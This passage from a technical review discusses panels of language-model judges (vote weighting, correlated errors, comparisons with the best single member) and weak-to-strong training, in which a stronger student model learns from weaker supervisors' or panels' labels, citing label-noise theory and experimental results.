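Kohli tried three ways of weighting the judges. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, assuming that judges err independently given the true label. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Judges that share mistakes often agree with one another, which can lead the method to overestimate their accuracy. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled questions gave 72.2% on MNLI. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%, probably because the estimated correlations were too noisy.

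*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from estimating weights without labels, so Kohli's results alone don't show that such methods fail. The study combined nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions. The label-free weights did about as well as weights fitted to correct labels. The panel also beat its best single model, even when that model's answer was chosen by a vote over an equal number of its own samples.

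Removing judges can help too. Kohli's nine-judge panel became more accurate on MNLI when any one of six judges was dropped. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors correlated strongly with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. But dropping it lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 2.14, which is another reason not to choose judges by that number alone.

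Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five or seven judges from their pool of 32. On all four of their data sets, some panels were more accurate than the panel of the most accurate judges. Replacing one or two of the top judges was enough to gain 0.7 to 2.7 points. In a related search that also aimed for more varied errors, the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy. They chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so luck accounts for part of these gains.

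### Panels compared with their best members

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early argument for panels. Across six data sets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge and cost less than a seventh as much. The baseline was a large model of the kind evaluators then commonly used alone, such as GPT-4. Kohli describes it as the average individual judge. Under either description, the result does not rule out that the panel did worse than its own best member.

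In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. Their vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but four of the models did better alone, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%.

Elgabry and Hamdi (2025), in *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs*, trained five small models to label the emotion in tweets and weighted their votes by confidence and past performance. The ensemble's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.5, compared with 93.2 for the best of five larger models. On a test set of about 3,000 tweets, that difference could easily be chance. They don't report scores for the five small models, so it is unclear how much the voting contributed. They do report that an earlier ensemble, which Bárcena Ruiz and Gil Herrera based on Condorcet's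 theorem, scored 93.7 on the same data, compared with 92.9 for its best member.

Four of these panels have figures for both the average and the best member:

| Panel | Average member | Best member | Panel's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nine judges, MNLI** | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| **15 models, Colombian law** | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| **Three versions of one model, council meetings** | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
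| **Earlier emotion ensemble (F1)** | 90.9 | 92.9 | 93.7 |

Every panel beat its average member. The Colombian-law panel did so by the widest margin, 9.7 points, but it lost to its best member because that member was 15.9 points above the average. In the panel that classified council speakers, the best member was only 1.2 points above the average. The further the best member is above the average, the more an unweighted panel must gain from voting to beat it.

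Shared errors limited the gain on Colombian law. Fifteen independent models with the same accuracies would have been right on at least 98% of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a plurality vote could not benefit from wrong votes being split among different options. Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. This figure is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions.

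Wrong votes are more likely to be split when models write their own answers. Liu had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem, then chose among them using either the most common answer among the twelve or the most common answer from a panel of models that included Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi. Using the panel's answer instead of Qwen's own most common answer raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems, and raised the number solved from 11 to 17 on a set of 30 competition problems. The mean correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for models in one family and 0.47 for models from different families.

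These gains are measured against resampling one model, so part of them may come from adding stronger models. Liu checked this by comparing groups of the same size and average accuracy. Groups of different models still solved 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more of the 30 problems. Liu also notes that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, which agrees with the result on Colombian law.

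The reliability of unanimous panels varied greatly between benchmarks. When four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 70.2% of the time on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems and 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The rate of shared wrong answers was higher on the olympiad problems (4.0%) than on the GPQA science benchmark (3.0%), although Liu suggests that shared misconceptions are mainly a problem in science. A developer therefore needs to measure how reliable unanimous verdicts are on the task at hand, even when the same models have done well on a similar one.

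## What a strong model learns from a panel's labels

Jury theorems and ensemble theory predict how accurate a panel's labels are. A developer who uses the labels to approve answers cares about that accuracy directly. But in weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the student) learns from the labels, and the developer wants the student to be accurate on new questions. More accurate labels don't always produce a more accurate student, because students copy some of their supervisors' errors but not others.

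### How the setting began

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. As a ceiling, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

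(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one experiment with images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, a student trained on its labels 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. Training on the supervisor's labels closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between 56.6% and 74.9%, or about 42%. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would close none of the gap.

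Most of the experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. When predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

### Two sets of labels, both 70% accurate

Suppose a developer has two large sets of solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect". The first set has random errors, so every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, whatever the solution. The second has recognisable errors, because the labels are wrong on the longest 30% of solutions and right on the rest.

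When errors are random, nothing about a solution helps predict whether its label is wrong. The student therefore predicts the labels best by following the true rule, which agrees with 70% of them. With enough data, it can learn that rule and judge every new solution correctly.

When errors are recognisable, the student can predict every label by learning the true rule and reversing it for long solutions, but it is then right on only 70% of solutions. Training favours this student over one that always applies the true rule, because that student would agree with only 70% of the labels.

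Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models. They took correct labels and flipped some, either at random or on the longest questions, until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on the random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on errors in the longest questions soon began to copy the errors.

They also tested simple classifiers that used a language model's internal representations of science questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate. They then randomly flipped some of one supervisor's labels. The student trained on these labels roughly matched the supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own errors.

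In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into every question, so students could easily copy it. The students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

### What label-noise theory guarantees

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a general version of the result for random errors in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. Let η be the probability that the true label of a given question is "correct", and let f be the probability that the supervisor flips the true label, whichever it is. The supervisor's label is then "correct" with probability

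η̄ = (1−f)η + f(1−η), which gives η̄ − ½ = (1−2f)(η − ½).

If the flip rate f is below one half, η̄ and η are on the same side of one half, so the best prediction of the supervisor's label is also the best prediction of the true label. This holds even if the flip rate varies from question to question, as long as it stays below one half on all of them. A flexible enough student with unlimited data will then find the best classifier for the true labels.

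With limited data, the flip rate still matters. Menon and colleagues show that a student's excess error (its error rate minus the best classifier's) on the true labels is at most its excess error on the supervisor's labels divided by 1 − 2f, where f is the highest flip rate on any question. If f is 0.3, the limit is 2.5 times the excess error on the supervisor's labels. If nine independent supervisors vote, f falls to 0.099 and the multiplier to about 1.25. Voting therefore halves the limit on the student's excess error, but it doesn't change the best classifier.

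The guarantee can fail if flip rates differ between the two labels. Suppose a supervisor accepts 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. Most wrong solutions are then labeled "correct", so a student that learns the more common label will accept everything. The acceptance rates still separate right solutions from wrong ones, and a developer with a few accurate labels could set a higher threshold for acceptance.

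There is also no guarantee when flip rates may exceed one half on some questions. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that, without correct labels or strong assumptions, the worst-case error of any method is proportional to the average noise rate. In the example with long solutions, a student can't tell from the labels alone whether the supervisor is wrong about long solutions or long solutions really follow a different rule.

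Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model's errors usually aren't random. An AI supervisor that always gives the same verdict on a question has a flip rate of either 0 or 1 on that question, so the theorem fails wherever the supervisor is wrong. The same reasoning can still apply to groups of questions that the student treats alike. If most labels in such a group are right, the student will tend to correct the rest.

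### Errors that voting removes and errors that the student removes

Voting removes errors that supervisors make separately, and a student removes errors that it can't predict. These are different properties, so there are four cases:

| | Student cannot predict the errors | Student can predict the errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisors err separately** | Voting removes them, and so does a student with enough data | Voting removes them, but a student of one supervisor copies them |
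| **Supervisors err together** | Voting leaves them, but a student with enough data removes them | Voting leaves them, and the student copies them |

A panel can therefore produce much better labels without producing a better student. In the two mixtures from the discussion of misleading questions, each supervisor is more often wrong than right on 20% of questions (mixture A) or on half of them (mixture B). With unlimited labelled questions, students would end up with these accuracies:

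| | Labels | Student that recognises misleading questions | Student that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixture A, one supervisor** | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| **Mixture A, 25 supervisors** | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| **Mixture B, one supervisor** | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| **Mixture B, 25 supervisors** | 57.7% | 50% | 100% |

A student that recognises the misleading questions learns the most common label on them, which is wrong. It then gives the same answers as an unlimited panel would, even if it learned from one supervisor. In mixture B, this makes it less accurate than its supervisor. A student that can't tell misleading questions from the others learns the true rule, because most of the labels it is trained on are right.

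Real students will fall between these extremes. More data can move a student towards copying, because the student can learn to predict more of its supervisor's habits. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly.

### When a panel still helps

**Labelled questions are scarce.** Suppose a student sorts solutions into kinds and gives each new solution the most common training label for its kind. The labels on one kind then act as a jury. If errors are random, Condorcet's formula gives the student's accuracy:

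| Training solutions of each kind | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One supervisor, labels 70% accurate** | 70.0% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| **Nine independent supervisors, labels 90.1% accurate** | 90.1% | 97.3% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The panel adds about 20 points when there is one solution of each kind, but less than two points when there are 25 of each. If unlabelled solutions are plentiful, a developer might get better results by spreading the same number of verdicts over more solutions. Nine verdicts on each of three solutions give an accuracy of 97.3%, while one verdict on each of 27 solutions gives 98.6%.

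**The student memorises its training labels.** A student that gives each new solution the label of the most similar one in its training data would be right 70% of the time with one supervisor and 90.1% with nine, however much data it had. In this case, any improvement in the labels' accuracy raises the student's accuracy by the same amount.

**The supervisors have different systematic errors.** Suppose each of three supervisors is wrong on a different 30% of questions, with no overlap, and the student can recognise all three groups. A student trained on one supervisor's labels will be right 70% of the time, however much data it gets. But at most one supervisor is wrong on any question, so the majority label is always right, and a student trained on the majority labels can be too. When scores are averaged, this benefit comes from disparity. If all three supervisors were wrong on the same 30%,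 the panel's student would do no better than a single supervisor's.

### Theories of why students surpass their supervisors

Theories of weak-to-strong training explain what might stop a student from copying errors. They make different assumptions about the errors themselves.

Lang and colleagues assume that wrongly labelled questions have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. A student that usually gives neighbours the same label can't reproduce a wrong label without contradicting many right ones. Some students can copy the same errors more easily than others. In their example, a rule labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A student that only counts words can match this rule perfectly by learning those two words, but a student that uses representations of whole sentences did better than the rule.

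In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) don't assume that the supervisor's errors are random. They assume that the student can represent the truth, that its possible predictions form a convex set (any average of two of them is also possible), and that it finds the closest fit to the labels in squared error. They then prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

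where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.09 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.04. The student improves by failing to fit some of the errors, and it can still copy any error that it is able to represent.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in its own training labels and that its bias is small. The student copies this noise where its features overlap with the supervisor's and averages most of it away elsewhere. Suppose the supervisor uses 100 features, the student uses 20, and they share ten. If the student trains on 2,000 labels, it copies the 10% of the supervisor's variance that lies in the shared features and keeps only 20/2,000, or 1%, of the rest, so its variance is about 11% of the supervisor's.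 Averaging supervisors trained on separate data would mainly help by reducing the variance in the shared features, since the student has already removed nearly all the rest.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), Xu, Yao and colleagues allow for bias in the supervisors. In their ideal case, the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. The student then avoids its supervisor's random variation around that average but keeps any bias in the average. They prove that a large enough student approaches this ideal in a simple regression model where the supervisor's parameters vary randomly around a mean. A student of one supervisor can thus get some of the benefit of averaging several.

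*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, the student copies the supervisor's errors in the directions it learns and strongly dampens them elsewhere, but whatever the supervisor can't represent at all limits how well the student can perform. If all the members of a panel have the same blind spot, averaging their labels can't raise this limit.

How a developer trains the student also matters. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories assume that the student has greater capacity than the supervisor, has heavier or different regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions), or stops training early. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can make up for a supervisor with too little regularization. They also describe students that learn easy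 features from the supervisor and draw on their own pretraining for harder ones.

Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. They had more success with a training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% on language tasks. A developer may therefore gain more from changing how the student learns than from adding supervisors.

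More accurate supervisors can still help the student greatly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error would cut the student's to a quarter. They also find conditions with smaller gains or none. They study wider supervisor networks, not votes among several supervisors.

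### Choosing supervisors for the student

Most of these theories consider a single supervisor. Li and Cai analyse several, for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. Training such a student on averaged labels gives the same predictions as training a separate student on each supervisor's labels and averaging the students' predictions. The ambiguity decomposition therefore applies to the students' predictions, and a panel helps to the extent that students trained on different supervisors' labels would predict differently.

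The best supervisors for the student may not be those that give the best labels. Suppose the student can represent the truth, and supervisors X and Y make uncorrelated errors. X has a mean squared error of 0.05, of which the student can represent 0.04. Y has an error of 0.10, of which the student can represent only 0.01. The student copies what it can represent and removes the rest:

| Training labels | Error of the labels | Error of the student |
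|---|---|---|
| **X alone** | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| **Y alone** | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| **Best average for the labels (2/3 X, 1/3 Y)** | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| **Best average for the student (1/5 X, 4/5 Y)** | 0.066 | 0.008 |

The student's error more than doubles when the panel's weights are chosen for the most accurate labels instead of the most accurate student. Li and Cai prove that adding a supervisor improves an optimally weighted panel when the cross-moment of its error with the panel's error is below the panel's mean squared error, counting only the parts of the errors that the student copies. The condition for labels is the same except for that restriction, so a supervisor that doesn't improve the labels might still improve the student, and the reverse is also possible.

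The supervisors' labels alone can't determine the best weights. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them are identical, but the true answers and the best weights differ. Telling such cases apart requires some correct labels, and the number required grows with the number of supervisors, not with the complexity of the student. With nine supervisors, true scores between 0 and 1, 1,000 correct labels and unlimited unlabelled questions, choosing the weights imperfectly adds at most 0.008 to the expected squared error. That bound is as large as the student's whole error in the example above.

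Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data and left open how often accurate supervisors make poor teachers in practice. Fine-tuning a whole language model is also not generally linear in the labels, so their formulas may not apply to it.

### Supervisors that resemble the student

Goel and colleagues tested whether language models learn more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. Before training, they used their CAPA measure to compare the student's mistakes with the supervisor's. The average accuracies over all 180 runs were:

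| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Student before training** | 75.1% |
| **Weak supervisor** | 79.2% |
| **Student trained on the supervisor's labels** | 82.5% |
| **Student trained on correct labels** | 86.3% |

By these averages, students recovered about 46% of the gap. They improved more on tasks where their mistakes were less like their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. But the correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so that difference accounted for much of the original relationship. As in the experiment with judges, the correlation doesn't establish cause.

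Goel and colleagues divided the test questions to find out where the improvement came from. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it had not copied most of these errors. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge gained from the supervisor. Some of this may be chance, because a second student trained on correct labels would probably also get some of those questions right.

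If the relationship is causal, a developer should choose panel members whose mistakes differ from the student's as well as from each other's. A varied panel could still share the student's mistakes and reinforce them.

### One supervisor compared with an ensemble

Xu and colleagues compared training students on one supervisor's labels with training them on an ensemble's. To build each ensemble, they fine-tuned copies of the same small model on separate parts of the data and combined their probabilities using the geometric rule that matches cross-entropy. GPT-2 models supervised larger GPT-2 models, and Qwen models with 1.8 billion parameters supervised students with 7 and 14 billion. The task was to tell positive from negative product reviews.

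Students of the ensemble consistently had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor, mainly because their variance was lower. However, bias contributed far more to the loss than variance did. The ensemble's advantage shrank as the students got larger, which fits the prediction that a stronger student can average out scattered errors by itself. All the supervisors started from the same pretrained model, so this experiment doesn't show whether supervisors from different model families would have reduced the bias.

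*EnsemW2S* measured the accuracy of both the labels and the students trained on them. Its ensemble combined weak models in a more elaborate way than a simple vote, and students trained on the ensemble's labels did better than students trained on one weak model's. But the ensemble itself was about as accurate as the student it trained, and more accurate than a student trained on one weak model's labels. Much of the improvement was therefore already in the labels, and a developer could have used the ensemble directly. That would not necessarily have taken less compute, because in most cases the ensemble's members together were about as large as the student.

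Better ways of combining labels may make little difference once a student has learned from them. Lang and colleagues cite a benchmark of simple labelling rules in which most methods of combining the rules' labels did not significantly beat a majority vote after the final classifier was trained. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students of weak supervisors still generally do worse than students trained on correct labels. To find out whether a panel is worth using for training, a developer can train one student on the panel's labels and another on a single supervisor's, then compare the two students on correctly labelled questions.
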